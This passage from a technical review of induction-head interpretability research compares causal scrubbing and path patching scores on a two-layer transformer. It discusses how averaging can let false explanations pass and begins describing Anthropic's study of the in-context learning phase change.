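Here m is the number of earlier occurrences of A followed by B, n is the number followed by some other token, and β is a constant that sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose that "ley" follows "urs" 10% of the time in general, that "urs" has appeared twice in the passage, followed by "ley" both times, and that β is 2. The second predictor raises the probability of "ley" from 10% to 86%. If "ley" does come next, the loss falls from 2.30 nats to 0.15.

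The adjustment can also increase the loss. Suppose the next token is instead "ery", which also follows "urs" 10% of the time in general. The second predictor reduces its probability to 0.2%, and the loss rises to 6.20 nats. The adjustment lowers the average loss only after tokens whose continuations tend to repeat. Redwood put a token A on the whitelist if the adjustment lowered the average loss after A by more than a small threshold.

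Only the last token of the context determines whether a prediction belongs to the test set. The set therefore includes passages where that token has not appeared before, and others where repeating what followed it earlier would be wrong. Redwood Research chose this rule to study how the model determines when to use induction, as well as how it performs induction. A mechanism that copied indiscriminately would do badly on this set. Redwood Research expects that other ways of choosing the tokens would give similar results, but this is a guess.

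### The loss to explain

On this test set, the intact model has a loss of 0.160. The loss is 0.213 when heads 1.5 and 1.6 run on the counterfactual text and the rest of the model runs on the reference text. The explanations have to account for this difference of 0.053, so a loss of 0.213 scores 0% and a loss of 0.160 scores 100%.

Taken at face value, these losses mean that the model gives the correct token a geometric mean probability of 85% when intact and 81% without working induction heads. The scores therefore measure how much of a fairly small improvement an explanation accounts for, and each percentage point represents about 0.0005 nats.

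The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* defines 0% as the loss after shuffling the correct answers among the model's predictions. The induction experiments instead define it as the loss after resampling the two heads. This is a much harder standard, because a model with two resampled heads still predicts far better than one whose answers are shuffled.

### Testing the three claims

In the first test, Chan and colleagues computed the induction heads' values from the reference text's embeddings plus first-layer outputs from the counterfactual text, and left the queries and keys unchanged. The score was 90%. This agrees fairly well with Elhage and colleagues' finding that V-composition contributes little, although a tenth of the effect is missing.

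They then did the same for the query, and the score was only 51%. The claim that only the current token's embedding matters for the query is badly wrong for these heads.

The test of the key is more demanding. It would have been possible to keep the whole output of head 0.0 and scramble everything else that reaches the key. But that would show only that the induction heads rely on head 0.0, not that they rely on it for the previous token. So the experiment divides the head's output by the position it came from. Write e for embeddings in the reference text, and use primes for anything from the counterfactual text. The key at position j then receives

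a′(j, j − 1) W_OV eⱼ₋₁ + Σ a′(j, k) W_OV e′ₖ

where the sum covers every position k except j − 1. Only the first term contains anything from the reference text, namely the identity of the previous token. Even the attention weights are counterfactual. If head 0.0 happened to put 80% of its attention on the previous token at that point in the other text, the record of "urs" at "ley" arrives at 80% strength. If it happened to attend elsewhere, the record almost disappears. The key still scored 79%.

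With all three restrictions applied at once, the score was 35%. The real induction heads reduce the loss from 0.213 to 0.160, while the standard explanation reduces it only to about 0.194. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* had helped make that explanation well known. The experimenters described the test to some of the researchers who wrote it and asked them to guess the score, and the guesses were roughly right. At least some of those researchers evidently regarded the explanation as a simplification.

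### Restoring what the explanation left out

Each revision lets more information from the reference text reach the induction heads. The first three score columns give the percentage of the loss recovered when the restrictions apply to one pathway alone, and the fourth when they apply to all three. The last column is the product of the first three score columns.

| Explanation | Query | Key | Value | All three | Product |
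|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard explanation | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% | 36% |
| Plus average first-layer attention | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% | 63% |
| Plus last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% | 77% |
| Four first-layer heads left unscrubbed | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% | 92% |
| Same-token heads treated as attending to themselves | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% | 86% |
| Plus atypical tokens | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% | 88% |

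**Average first-layer attention.** Many first-layer heads give a good part of their attention to the current token. At the second layer, the residual stream at "urs" therefore contains the token's embedding plus several transformed copies of it. Induction heads are trained on this sum, so the embedding alone is an unusual input for them. Chan and colleagues therefore let the induction heads receive the current token through all eight first-layer heads for the query and the value, and the previous token through all of them for the key. The attention weights still come from the counterfactual text, so the induction heads can use only the first layer's typical behaviour, not its response to this particular passage.

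The query's score rises from 51% to 76%, and the joint score from 35% to 62%. This is the largest gain from any of the refinements, and it requires no change to the algorithm, since the query still contains only the current token's identity and the key still contains the previous token's. The standard explanation was wrong to assume that the identity arrives only through the embedding.

The next revision lets the query and the key draw on the current token and the two before it. Redwood thought this might help for two reasons. An induction head might respond more strongly when two tokens match instead of one, as "D" and "urs" both do in the Dursley passage. Or the key might encode something about [B] itself, so that the head copies some tokens more readily than others. Of the sets of positions Redwood tried, these three were the smallest that captured nearly all of the benefit.

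The joint score rises to 76%. Unlike the previous gain, this one shows that the heads use information that the standard explanation excludes altogether. The natural guess is that they use it to match on two tokens, given the extra first-layer head in Elhage and colleagues' corrected figure, but the experiment can't show this because it only controls which tokens' information reaches the heads.

Three of the first-layer heads (0.2 and 0.5 clearly, 0.1 to some extent) tend to attend to every copy of the current token. In a passage about American politics, head 0.2 attended from the last "Democratic" to all the occurrences of "Democratic". This model never adds position to the values, so they depend only on the token. If four occurrences each received 25% of the attention, the head would write exactly what it would write if it attended only to the last one.

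The scrubbing procedure handles such heads badly because it borrows the attention pattern from another text, where the copies of the current token are in different places or absent. If the borrowed pattern puts 30% of its weight on the current position, only 30% of the usual signal comes from "Democratic", and most of the rest comes from an unrelated text. The explanation then scores lower even though it was right about what the head contributes.

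Redwood Research first dealt with this by leaving the three same-token heads and the previous-token head completely unscrubbed in the query and the key, which raised the joint score to 91%.

**Treating same-token heads as attending to themselves.** This version replaces the blanket exemption with a claim about what the same-token heads do. It rewrites each one's output at position i as

output = W_OV eᵢ + (output − W_OV eᵢ)

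The first term is what the head would write if it attended only to its own position, and the bracket is everything else it writes. For the query, the experimenter keeps the first term from the reference text and takes the bracket from the counterfactual text. The query scores 97%, almost the same as with the heads unchanged. The experimenter treats the key as in the three-token version, and the joint score is 86%.

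Most of what the explanation still misses about the key comes from tokens where head 0.0 departs from its usual pattern of attending to the previous token. In "I've", the tokenizer splits the curly apostrophe into two tokens, and the head skips both and attends from "ve" to "I". After "a", it tends to attend two places back, and at a full stop it often attends more than usual to the full stop itself. If a borrowed attention pattern contains one of these exceptions at a position that matters for the match, the induction head fails to find the match.

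Redwood Research wrote a simple classifier that labels a position atypical if the previous token is part of one of four common quotation marks, if the previous token is "a" or "an", or if the current token is a full stop or "to". Head 0.0 may borrow its attention only from a text in which the same position has the same label. This is the only hypothesis in the series that uses the first kind of swap, between equivalent inputs. The key's score rises from 91% to 94%, and the joint score reaches 89%. One sentence of the write-up gives the key's gain as 94% to 97%, which contradicts its own lists of results. Redwood calls this last hypothesis clearly somewhat wrong, because different atypical tokens affect the head differently, and expects it would be easy to improve.

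The joint scores roughly account for the 65 percentage points that the standard explanation misses. Allowing the same tokens to arrive through other first-layer heads restores 27 of them, and treating the same-token heads properly restores another 10. Both changes mostly concern the route information takes through the heads rather than its content. Adding neighbouring tokens restores 14, and the atypical tokens 3, which leaves 11 still missing. The exact split would change if the revisions came in a different order, but it seems fair to conclude that the standard explanation describes the algorithm considerably better than it describes the route.

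### Why the joint score is so low

The three claims score 51%, 79% and 90% when tested separately, but only 35% when tested together. The joint score is close to the product of the separate ones, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36. In every row of the table, the product is within 1.5 percentage points of the measured result. Chan and colleagues do not discuss this relationship.

The structure of an attention head suggests why. The head uses the query and key together to find the right position, then copies from it. The attention score is the product of the query and key, so if scrubbing leaves half of the useful part of the query and 80% of the useful part of the key, the score for the match keeps only 40% of its strength. The attention weight then multiplies the value. Alternatively, each scrub may disrupt its own input (the query, key or value) in some proportion of cases, independently of the others,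 so that the head works only in cases where all three are intact.

Neither argument implies that the numbers should multiply exactly. The softmax and the logarithm in the loss are nonlinear, and the three scrubs share a counterfactual text, so their failures may not be independent.

The six rows are also weaker evidence for the pattern than they appear. If the shortfalls added instead, the first row's 49, 21 and 10 points would leave a joint score of 20%, which is much too low. But when the shortfalls are small, adding them gives almost the same answer as multiplying the scores (both predict 88% in the last row), so only the first two rows help to distinguish the methods, and the second does so only slightly. All six rows come from one model and one set of paired texts, and five of them share the same score for the value.

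For comparison, two sets of claims about the bracket classifier scored 88% and 84% separately and 72% together. Adding their shortfalls of 12 and 16 points gives a predicted joint score of 72%, while multiplying the two scores gives 74%. Redwood Research describes the losses as roughly additive.

The simple rule that an explanation is as good as its weakest claim also fails badly, predicting 51% for the first row. Three claims that each score 80% could easily score only about 50% together, which is a good reason to be wary of studies that test the query, the key and the value only one at a time.

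### Fit against specificity

The joint score falls from 91% to 86% between the fourth and fifth rows of the table, but Redwood Research regarded this as progress. They were happy with the 91% score but not with the explanation behind it, which identifies four first-layer heads as important to the queries and keys but omits what they contribute. The test therefore preserves everything those heads write, including effects that nobody has thought of. The 86% explanation includes a specific claim about three of the heads, that for the purposes of the query they might as well attend only to the current token.

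Making the explanation more specific lowers the query's separate score by only one point, from 98% to 97%. Most of the fall in the joint score comes from the key, whose separate score drops from 97% to 91% because the experiment scrubs its first-layer inputs again. The explanation of the key therefore has a real gap, and the classifier of atypical tokens fills about half of it.

Scores normally fall as explanations become more specific, because a more specific explanation permits more swaps and each swap could expose an error. The 89% explanation is better supported than the 35% one, but part of its higher score comes from permitting fewer swaps. The standard explanation takes three short sentences, while its successor needs three token positions, a special rule for three heads and a list of punctuation marks.

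There is no agreed way to weigh the two qualities against each other. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* says that more specific explanations are preferable, other things being equal, but leaves open how to reward them. One suggestion is to give each hypothesis a budget for how far it may narrow the random choice of replacements.

Making a hypothesis more specific can also sometimes raise the score. In one experiment on the bracket classifier, the input to one head was a sum of several terms. The score was 77% when each position's whole sum came from one text, 81% when the sum was split into two groups of terms from different texts, and 84% when it was split into four. Chan and colleagues rejected the improvement as illegitimate because some of the borrowed inputs contained a misleading signal that the string was unbalanced, and mixing terms from several texts diluted that signal. They propose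 letting an adversary require the terms to come from the same text whenever the hypothesis allows it, which would bring the score back to 77%.

### How much the scores can prove

Even the best of these hypotheses specifies only which information reaches the induction heads. None includes the claim that the QK circuit matches identical tokens or that the OV circuit copies. A pair of heads that used the same inputs to reduce the loss in an entirely different way would get the same 89%. The evidence for matching and copying has to come from elsewhere, such as Elhage and colleagues' work with eigenvalues and random sequences. Redwood Research says that its hypotheses are not fully specific or fully understandable to a human, and that it meant the exercise mainly as a demonstration of the method.

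The 89% figure is for whitelisted tokens, where exact repetition tends to be useful for prediction. When Redwood repeated the experiments on all tokens, the explanations recovered less of the loss, possibly because the induction heads have other uses elsewhere. One candidate is "soft" induction, in which the model becomes more likely to predict something like [B] after something like [A] if [A][B] appeared earlier.

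A false explanation can also score highly. Suppose an induction head adds 10 to the correct token's logit, a second head subtracts 3, and other components add 3, for a total of 10. An explanation that mentions only the induction head also gives 10, so it appears complete even though it misses the other two effects. The same could happen with routes into heads 1.5 and 1.6. If some of the discarded inputs normally weaken these heads' effect, removing them would raise the explanation's score. Errors can also cancel across examples when scrubbing improves performance on some inputs and worsens it on others, as *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* found in tests on artificial networks.

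Swapping inputs that a hypothesis treats as equivalent can also inflate the score, because a false hypothesis can leak the correct answer into the model. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes a guessing game with easy and hard rounds. The model can't work out the answers, so it guesses in easy rounds (2 points if right, −1 if wrong) and says "I don't know" in hard ones (0 points), where a correct answer would earn 10. Suppose someone falsely claims that the model outputs the correct answer in hard rounds. Scrubbing then replaces a hard input with one that should have the same output under that claim, and half the time this is an easy input on which the model happened to guess that answer. The scrubbed model therefore gets half the hard rounds right, and its average score rises from 0.25 points to about 2.6. In the induction ladder, only the atypical-token classifier uses swaps of this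 kind, and its labels carry almost no information about the next token, so this problem is unlikely to have inflated the 89%.

Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote Redwood Research's post, became less confident about the scores. A few months after publication, he commented on the post, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." He would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it scored something like 95%, but he no longer knew how to judge the lower scores their explanations had received. In a later review, he took the experiments as proof that induction heads are not the simple circuit many people had claimed, and said that such negative results had led the group to abandon interpretability research. The 35% score supports his claim if "simple circuit" means the exact wiring, but supports it less if the term means the algorithm, because letting the same tokens arrive by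 other routes recovered much of the loss.

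## Path patching on a two-layer model: from 28% to 74%

In 2023, Goldowsky-Dill, who had helped develop causal scrubbing, and three colleagues at Redwood Research tested the standard explanation again with a method called path patching. The explanation scored 28.2%, and the best of three revisions scored 73.5%. These scores are lower than the 35% and 89% from causal scrubbing, but this test covers every token in the text and measures errors differently.

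### Giving each path its own input

Path patching began as a way to measure how one attention head affects another. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) used it to find the heads with which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a drink to". To measure the direct effect of one head (the sender) on the query, key or value of another (the receiver), the experimenter does the following:

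1. Run the model on the original text and save every head's output.
2. Run it on a new text and save every head's output.
3. Run it on the original text with all heads frozen at their original outputs, except the sender, which gets its output from the new text. Save the receiver's query, key or value.
4. Run it on the original text once more, replacing only that query, key or value with the saved one, and measure the change in the logits.

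The freezing in step 3 matters because the sender could otherwise influence the receiver through a third head.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended this to any set of paths from the input to the output. The difficulty is that paths share components. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its result to what it received:

output = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

Suppose that f₀ doubles its input and f₁ squares its own. On a reference input of 1, the output is 3² + 3 = 12. Now suppose a researcher thinks that f₀ affects the output directly but that f₁ doesn't use what f₀ writes. Replacing f₀'s result with its result on a counterfactual input, say 2, doesn't test this claim about f₁ in isolation, because it also changes f₀'s direct contribution to the output, which becomes 5² + 5 = 30.

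The remedy is to copy f₀, so that one copy feeds f₁ and the other feeds the output. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call this operation Treeify. It copies every shared component until each path has an input of its own:

output = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

If all four inputs are equal, the result is the same as before. If x₃ is 2 and the others are 1, the output would be 12 if the researcher's claim were true. It is 5² + 3 = 28, so the claim is false.

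The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so copying everything soon takes a lot of compute. *Observable Propagation* (2023) describes a version that avoids Treeify when the experimenter needs to measure only one path at a time. *APP* (2025) automates the older sender-and-receiver form. It works backwards from the logits and keeps the heads whose influence exceeds two thresholds.

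All the discarded paths receive the same counterfactual text. This saves computation, since the model can reuse any result that depends only on that text. It also keeps paths that cancel each other from appearing important. Suppose that on the data of interest f₀ roughly cancels the direct path by outputting −x. Each path matters on its own, but together they contribute almost nothing, so the researcher should be able to ignore both. The test correctly allows this when the paths share a counterfactual text, because they still cancel, which they would not do if each received a different text.

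Path patching is a special case of causal scrubbing that omits swaps between inputs the hypothesis treats as equivalent. Chan and colleagues had hardly used those swaps on induction heads and had also paired each text with a single counterfactual. The two studies' interventions are therefore very similar, and most of the difference lies in how the researchers scored them.

### A score that does not let errors cancel

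The average unexplained effect of an explanation is the average difference between the full model and the model restricted to the important paths. The difference can be any measure of dissimilarity between two outputs. For induction heads, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the absolute difference in loss on each token:

unexplained effect = average of | loss under the explanation − full loss |

The average total effect is the same quantity when no paths are important, so that the whole input is counterfactual. The score is

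proportion explained = 1 − unexplained effect / total effect

The causal scrubbing experiments calculate the fraction recovered by averaging the losses before subtracting them. Suppose the full model has a loss of 2.0 nats on each of two tokens and the damaged model has a loss of 3.0 on each. The model restricted to the explanation has losses of 2.5 and 1.5, so its errors are +0.5 and −0.5. Its average loss is 2.0, the same as the full model's, so the fraction recovered is 100%. But the average absolute error is 0.5 and the total effect is 1.0, so the proportion explained is only 50%.

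As with the fraction recovered, a heavily damaged baseline would inflate the score. The baseline in the induction experiments is mild because it sends counterfactual text only through the two induction heads. This raises or lowers the loss on each token by an average of 0.702 nats. A score of 0% therefore means the explanation does no better than ignoring the induction heads, and 100% means it reproduces the loss on every token.

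### The model

The network matches the one in the causal scrubbing experiments in its architecture, its training data and the length of its test passages. The head numbers also match, with 0.0 as the previous-token head and 1.5 and 1.6 as the induction heads. Head numbers are arbitrary, so two separately trained networks would be unlikely to agree on all three. It is probably the same network, but Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues do not say so. The only link they state is that one of their test sets uses the token selection from the earlier work.

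### From 28.2% to 55.2%

The running example comes from Carly Rae Jepsen's song "Call Me Maybe", in which "I missed you so bad" is followed by "I missed you so". At the first "so" the model predicts "much", and at the second it correctly predicts "bad". (The far larger GPT-NeoX-20B has memorised the lyric and, with more context, can predict "bad" the first time.) As before, i is the position of the second [A], here "so", and j is the position of [B], here "bad".

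The initial explanation is the standard one, but its claim about the key is looser than in the causal scrubbing test. It keeps everything that head 0.0 passes on from any token up to j, whereas Chan and colleagues kept only the previous token's identity. In the song, the explanation includes 13 paths for the key and one each for the query and the value.

| Explanation | Value | Query | Key | Query and key | All three |
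|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 64.1% | 48.7% | 53.3% | not given | 28.2% |
| Same tokens through all first-layer heads | 86.2% | 72.6% | 55.8% | 52.5% | 48.6% |
| Three-token window | as above | not given | not given | 59.5% | 55.2% |
| Attended token added to the key of head 1.5 | not given | not given | not given | not given | 73.5% |

(A second table in the paper gives the first key score as 53.5%.)

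The first revision, which lets the current token reach the query and the value through all eight first-layer heads, helps as much under path patching as it did under causal scrubbing. It adds more than 20 points to the query score, the value score and the joint score.

For the query's test, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues computed the query on a spliced text, with the last token from the reference text and everything before it from the counterfactual. Chan and colleagues had needed a special rule to handle first-layer heads that attend to every copy of the current token. Splicing probably avoids this problem, because the current token is often the only copy in the spliced text, so such a head would attend to the current token's position and produce its usual output.

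The key improves only slightly, from about 53% to 55.8%. The revision gives it the previous token through all eight heads, but removes the older tokens that head 0.0 could pass on before. The additional routes should have helped, so the older tokens were probably useful too. Head 0.0 attends almost entirely to the previous token, but other heads, particularly head 0.6, attend to several recent ones. The induction heads could therefore match on two or three tokens instead of one.

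The next version gives the query the tokens at i − 2, i − 1 and i, and the key the tokens at j − 3, j − 2 and j − 1. These are the two stretches of text compared in a longer match. Three tokens is the shortest window that performed well, and it raises the joint score from 48.6% to 55.2%.

This is better evidence for longer matches than causal scrubbing provided. In Chan and colleagues' three-token version, the key also contained [B] itself, so the gain could have come from heads that copy some tokens more readily than others. Here the key contains only what came before [B], which rules out that explanation. The evidence is still indirect, and the gain is fairly small.

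### Parroting

The explanation now contained every path that induction should need, yet almost half of the effect was missing. To find out where, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues examined individual texts. They fixed one reference text, sampled many counterfactual texts and computed the average change in loss at each token. This time they kept the sign of the change to see whether the patched model did better or worse than the original.

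One text was an article about the musician Jon Batiste, whose band played the Newport Folk Festival and then the Newport Jazz Festival. At the second "Newport", the original model applies the induction rule and wrongly predicts "Folk". Giving head 1.5 only counterfactual text disabled it, which made the model less likely to make this mistake and lowered its loss on "Jazz".

The patched model also did worse on some words that had appeared before, such as "Newport" and "Bat", the first token of "Batiste". Induction might explain "Newport", which follows "the" both times. It is a weaker explanation for "Bat", which first follows "Jon" and then "Mr.", so a head that matched the preceding token would not attend to the earlier "Bat".

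Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues propose that head 1.5 has a second function, which they call parroting: it uses a token's earlier appearance as evidence that the token will appear again. The QK circuit could implement this by giving each earlier token a score that reflects how often such tokens recurred in training, regardless of the current token. A name like "Batiste" would score higher than a word like "inevitably". These scores add to the prefix-matching scores before the softmax, and the OV circuit copies the tokens the head attends to.

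The attention patterns support this. In other texts, head 1.5 repeatedly attends to proper nouns such as "Brazil" and "UFC", regardless of context. It still meets the usual definition of an induction head, since it matches prefixes and copies, but it also copies without a matching prefix.

Parroting requires the key at a position to encode the token at that position. In the standard explanation, the key encodes only what came before. Adding the missing paths to the key of head 1.5, both directly from the embedding and through the first-layer heads, raises the joint score from 55.2% to 73.5%.

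This gain of 18.3 points shows that head 1.5 uses the identity of the token it might attend to, but not that parroting is the only use. A head that performed ordinary induction, but more strongly when [B] was a name, would need exactly the same paths. Parroting is the more natural reading because the attention patterns show the head attending to names where no prefix matches.

### Scores on selected tokens

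If head 1.5 has two functions, an explanation limited to induction should do better where induction is useful. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the three-token explanation on two subsets of tokens. The induction subset uses the whitelist from the causal scrubbing work. The repeats subset contains tokens that had already appeared in the text, excluding the 200 most common tokens in the validation data. The last column is calculated from the effects they report in nats.

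| | Unexplained effect | Baseline | Proportion explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 0.244 | 0.432 | 43.5% |
| Induction subset | 0.219 | 0.907 | 75.9% |
| Repeats subset | 0.777 | 1.444 | 46.2% |

The explanation does far better on the induction subset, as it should. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also say it does worse on the repeats subset, which is true of the unexplained effect. As a proportion of the baseline, however, its score is slightly higher on the repeats subset than on the full dataset. So only the comparison with the induction subset, not the one with all tokens, supports parroting.

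The figures for the full dataset are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The baseline here is 0.432, but earlier it was 0.702, and the score for this explanation was 55.2%. An unexplained effect of 0.244 gives a score of 43.5% with the baseline of 0.432 and 65.2% with 0.702. The appendices define the subsets but do not explain the difference. The figures may be for head 1.5 alone, the subject of that part of the paper, and so would not have to match those for both heads, but this is only a guess.

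The baseline of 0.907 also doesn't match the causal scrubbing results. On the whitelisted tokens, Redwood had reported an average loss of 0.160 for the intact model and 0.213 with the induction heads resampled. Losses are never negative, so the average absolute difference between these two sets of losses cannot exceed the sum of their averages, 0.373, which is less than half the baseline. If both studies resampled the same heads of the same model on the same tokens, they must have averaged the losses differently.

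The earlier averages may have included all tokens, with those off the whitelist counted as zero. The loss per whitelisted token would then be much higher than 0.160, and the model would be a much worse predictor than it appears. The percentages recovered would not change, because all three losses would have been divided by the same number.

### Why the scores are lower than causal scrubbing's

The two studies' explanations are most alike in their first three versions. The standard explanation scored 35% under causal scrubbing and 28.2% under path patching. With the same tokens arriving through all first-layer heads, the scores were 62% and 48.6%, and with a three-token window they were 76% and 55.2%. As the explanations improved, the gap between the two methods' scores widened from 6.8 to 20.8 percentage points.

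One obvious reason is the choice of tokens. Chan and colleagues' scores fell when they included tokens outside the whitelist, and the path patching experiments used all tokens from the start, including the many on which head 1.5 may be parroting.

The other reason is the absolute value, which stops an improvement on one token from offsetting an error on another. This doesn't always lower the score, because it also enlarges the baseline. Suppose that resampling the induction heads raises the loss by 1.0 nats on one token and lowers it by 0.9 on another, as might happen with "Jazz". If an explanation leaves the loss 0.1 too high on the first token and exactly right on the second, the average damage and the average remaining error are both 0.05 nats, so the fraction recovered is 0%. With absolute values, the averages are 0.95 and 0.05, so the proportion explained is 95%.

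The subset results suggest that the choice of tokens accounts for most of the gap, at least for the three-token explanation. On the whitelisted tokens, that explanation scores 75.9% by the absolute measure, while its counterpart scored 76% by the difference of averages. The close agreement is partly luck, because the two explanations give the key different tokens and treat attention differently, and the baseline for the subsets is uncertain.

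The scores for the three pathways also combine differently than they did under causal scrubbing, where the joint score was close to the product of the separate ones. Here the joint score is higher than the product. For the initial explanation, the product is 0.641 × 0.487 × 0.533 = 0.17 and the measured joint score is 0.28. For the second version, the product is 0.35 and the measured joint score is 0.49.

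A plausible reason is that the score uses the absolute error on each token, and errors of opposite sign partly cancel when combined. If scrubbing the query raises the loss on a token by 0.5 and scrubbing the key lowers it by 0.3, doing both might raise it by only 0.2. Independent errors that vary in sign tend to combine roughly as the square root of the sum of their squares. Applying this to the shortfalls of the initial explanation (0.359, 0.513 and 0.467) gives a combined shortfall of 0.78 and a score of 22%. For the second version it gives a score of 46%. Both are closer to the measured 28% and 49% than the products are, although two cases are not much of a test. The multiplication found under causal scrubbing may therefore depend on the scoring method as much as on how attention heads work.

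### False explanations that pass

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* shows how badly cancellation can mislead. Its tests use small artificial programs instead of trained networks, so the correct explanation is known in advance.

The method did well at first. One program added four digits in a fixed order, and the tests tried each of the 24 possible orders as a hypothesis. The scrubbed loss was 0 for the correct order and its equivalents, and it grew as the hypothesized order departed further from the real one.

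It failed on a program that added up a list of numbers but always gave an answer 2 too high. The last number in each list was either 1 or −1. The false explanation was that the program ignored this last number. Scrubbing therefore replaced it at random:

- In a quarter of cases 1 became −1, which lowered the answer by 2 and made it exactly right.
- In another quarter −1 became 1, and the error rose to 4.
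- In the remaining half nothing changed, and the error stayed at 2.

The average error was still 2, so the false explanation recovered 100% of the loss. Random answers had an average error of 6, so the program did contain something to explain. The absolute measure would have shown the mistake, because the error changes by 2 in half the cases, which makes the unexplained effect 1.

Another false explanation passed on a program that was given two bits and had to return 1 if they differed and 0 otherwise. The program actually returned the first bit, and the false explanation was that it returned the second. Its average error was 0.50 before scrubbing and 0.51 after. This example is weaker because random answers also have an average error of 0.50, so the program had no good performance for an explanation to recover.

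Cancellation is possible because both programs make many mistakes. If a model were always right, changes to its predictions could only make them worse, so there would be no improvements to offset the new errors. A two-layer transformer predicting web text is wrong much of the time, so cancellation is a real risk in studies of induction heads.

In a third case, which did not involve averaging, a program compared two positive digits by checking whether 1/x₀ < 1/x₁, and the explanation was that it checked whether x₀ > x₁. The two tests always agree for positive numbers, so the scrubbed loss was 0. The explanation correctly describes what the program computes but not how, and no comparison of outputs on this data could reveal the error, though the two tests disagree on numbers of opposite sign.

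In the discussion below the post, one of the developers of causal scrubbing accepted that false explanations can pass. He suggested thinking of the method as deriving a strong prediction from an explanation. A failed prediction counts against the explanation, but a false explanation can lead to a true prediction. He also proposed choosing the permitted swaps that make the explanation look worst, instead of making all of them at random. Someone replying on the post's side agreed that looking at the worst case would avoid the main examples, but expected it to be less informative about how wrong an explanation is.

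Other commenters proposed averaging the absolute difference on each example, as path patching does, or comparing the two models' output probabilities directly. Redwood's side objected that researchers sometimes want to explain only an average. If part of a model's behaviour is random noise, a measure based on individual examples penalises an explanation for failing to reproduce the noise. Redwood Research had made the same point in its appendix, noting that such a measure would require explaining everything a randomly initialised network does.

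Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues see a use for averages too. Suppose a researcher wants to know where a model stores facts about the size of animals, and asks it which of two animals is bigger. Some components will push the model towards whichever animal has the more common name. If half the questions ask which is smaller, the effect of those components cancels out in the average, and the researcher can set them aside.

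A commenter gave what seems to be the best answer to the argument about noise. A component that has no net effect on one set of texts may matter a lot on another, so an explanation that omits it will give poor predictions there. In the induction experiments, the researchers found parroting, which was not noise, by looking at differences on individual tokens.

Averages can hide large disagreements in trained models as well. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) examined the 26 heads that *Interpretability in the Wild* had identified in GPT-2 small. When everything else was replaced by its average, these heads recovered 95.6% of the model's average preference for the right name over the wrong one. They made the same choice as the full model on 99.5% of the sentences it completed correctly, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Errors are rare on this task (225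 in one test set of 26,000), so they barely affect the average.

Some disagreement on errors is expected, because the model's choice is often close in these cases and a small disturbance can reverse it. But the gap remained when Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that were equally close. In a separate test, restoring selected heads that the explanation had left out raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.41 percentage points, so the omitted heads were having a systematic effect.

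Scores for individual examples can mislead in the opposite direction. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, studied a common score that, for each example, divides the effect of the explained parts by the full model's effect. They found that the worst scores tend to come from examples where the full model's effect is small. If that effect is 0.01 and the explained parts produce 0.05, the ratio is 5, when a perfect match would give 1, although the difference is only 0.04. Path patching avoids this problem because it averages the absolute differences before dividing once by the baseline.

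## Anthropic's study across model sizes: do induction heads account for in-context learning?

Causal scrubbing and path patching test how an induction head works. How much the heads matter to the rest of the model is a separate question. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, published by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic in March 2022, gives the best-known answer. It proposes that induction heads might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning in large transformers. In-context learning means using the text in the input without changing the model's weights.

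Olsson and colleagues called their evidence preliminary and indirect. Later experiments support the proposal under one common meaning of "in-context learning" and count against it under another.

### Three scores

Large models with MLPs are too complicated to understand from their weights, so Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by their behaviour on random tokens.

The prefix-matching score is the average share of attention that a head gives to the tokens that followed earlier copies of the current one. A head that always gave all its attention to those tokens would score 1. To measure the score, Anthropic's researchers drew 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common ones, and repeated the sequence four times.

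The copying score measures how a head's output directly affects the logits. Olsson and colleagues subtracted the average change, ignored any logits that fell, and calculated how much of the remaining increase went to the attended token. They scaled the result so that a head scores 1 if it raises only the attended token and −1 if it raises only others.

Anthropic's models with more than 16 layers contain a few heads that match prefixes but have negative copying scores, so a head's attention alone doesn't show whether it copies. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces induction heads in two small models back to their training data, also found that attention alone was an inadequate guide. A probe that measured only prefix matching was worse at finding the training examples that promote induction than one that also used the head's output.

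The in-context learning score, which describes the whole model, is the average loss on the 50th token of a text minus the average loss on the 500th, measured on 10,000 texts. The original definition subtracts in the other order, so its scores are negative. If the loss falls from 3.0 nats at token 50 to 2.6 at token 500, the score is 0.4, and the model gives the actual token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, as a geometric mean over the texts.

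This score includes any benefit from the extra 450 tokens, whether it comes from repeating a surname or inferring the topic of the text. Many researchers use "in-context learning" more narrowly to mean few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains several solved examples of a task and the model must solve another. Olsson and colleagues preferred the broad measure because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks, but they acknowledged that it doesn't isolate specific behaviours.

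### The phase change

The study covers 34 models. Twenty-four are small, with one to six layers. Half of these have MLPs, and each design has two versions trained on different datasets. Six are full-scale models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters, and the other four belong to an experiment with a modified architecture. Olsson and colleagues trained each model once and saved snapshots during training, 200 for each small model and 14 or 15 for each full-scale one.

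In models with more than one layer, the in-context learning score rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. This happened after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or 1 to 3 billion in the small models. Some heads' prefix-matching scores rose sharply in the same period, and the training loss briefly fell faster, leaving a bump in the curve. Olsson and colleagues call this the phase change. Ordinary one-layer models, which can't form induction heads, showed no bump and never developed much in-context learning.

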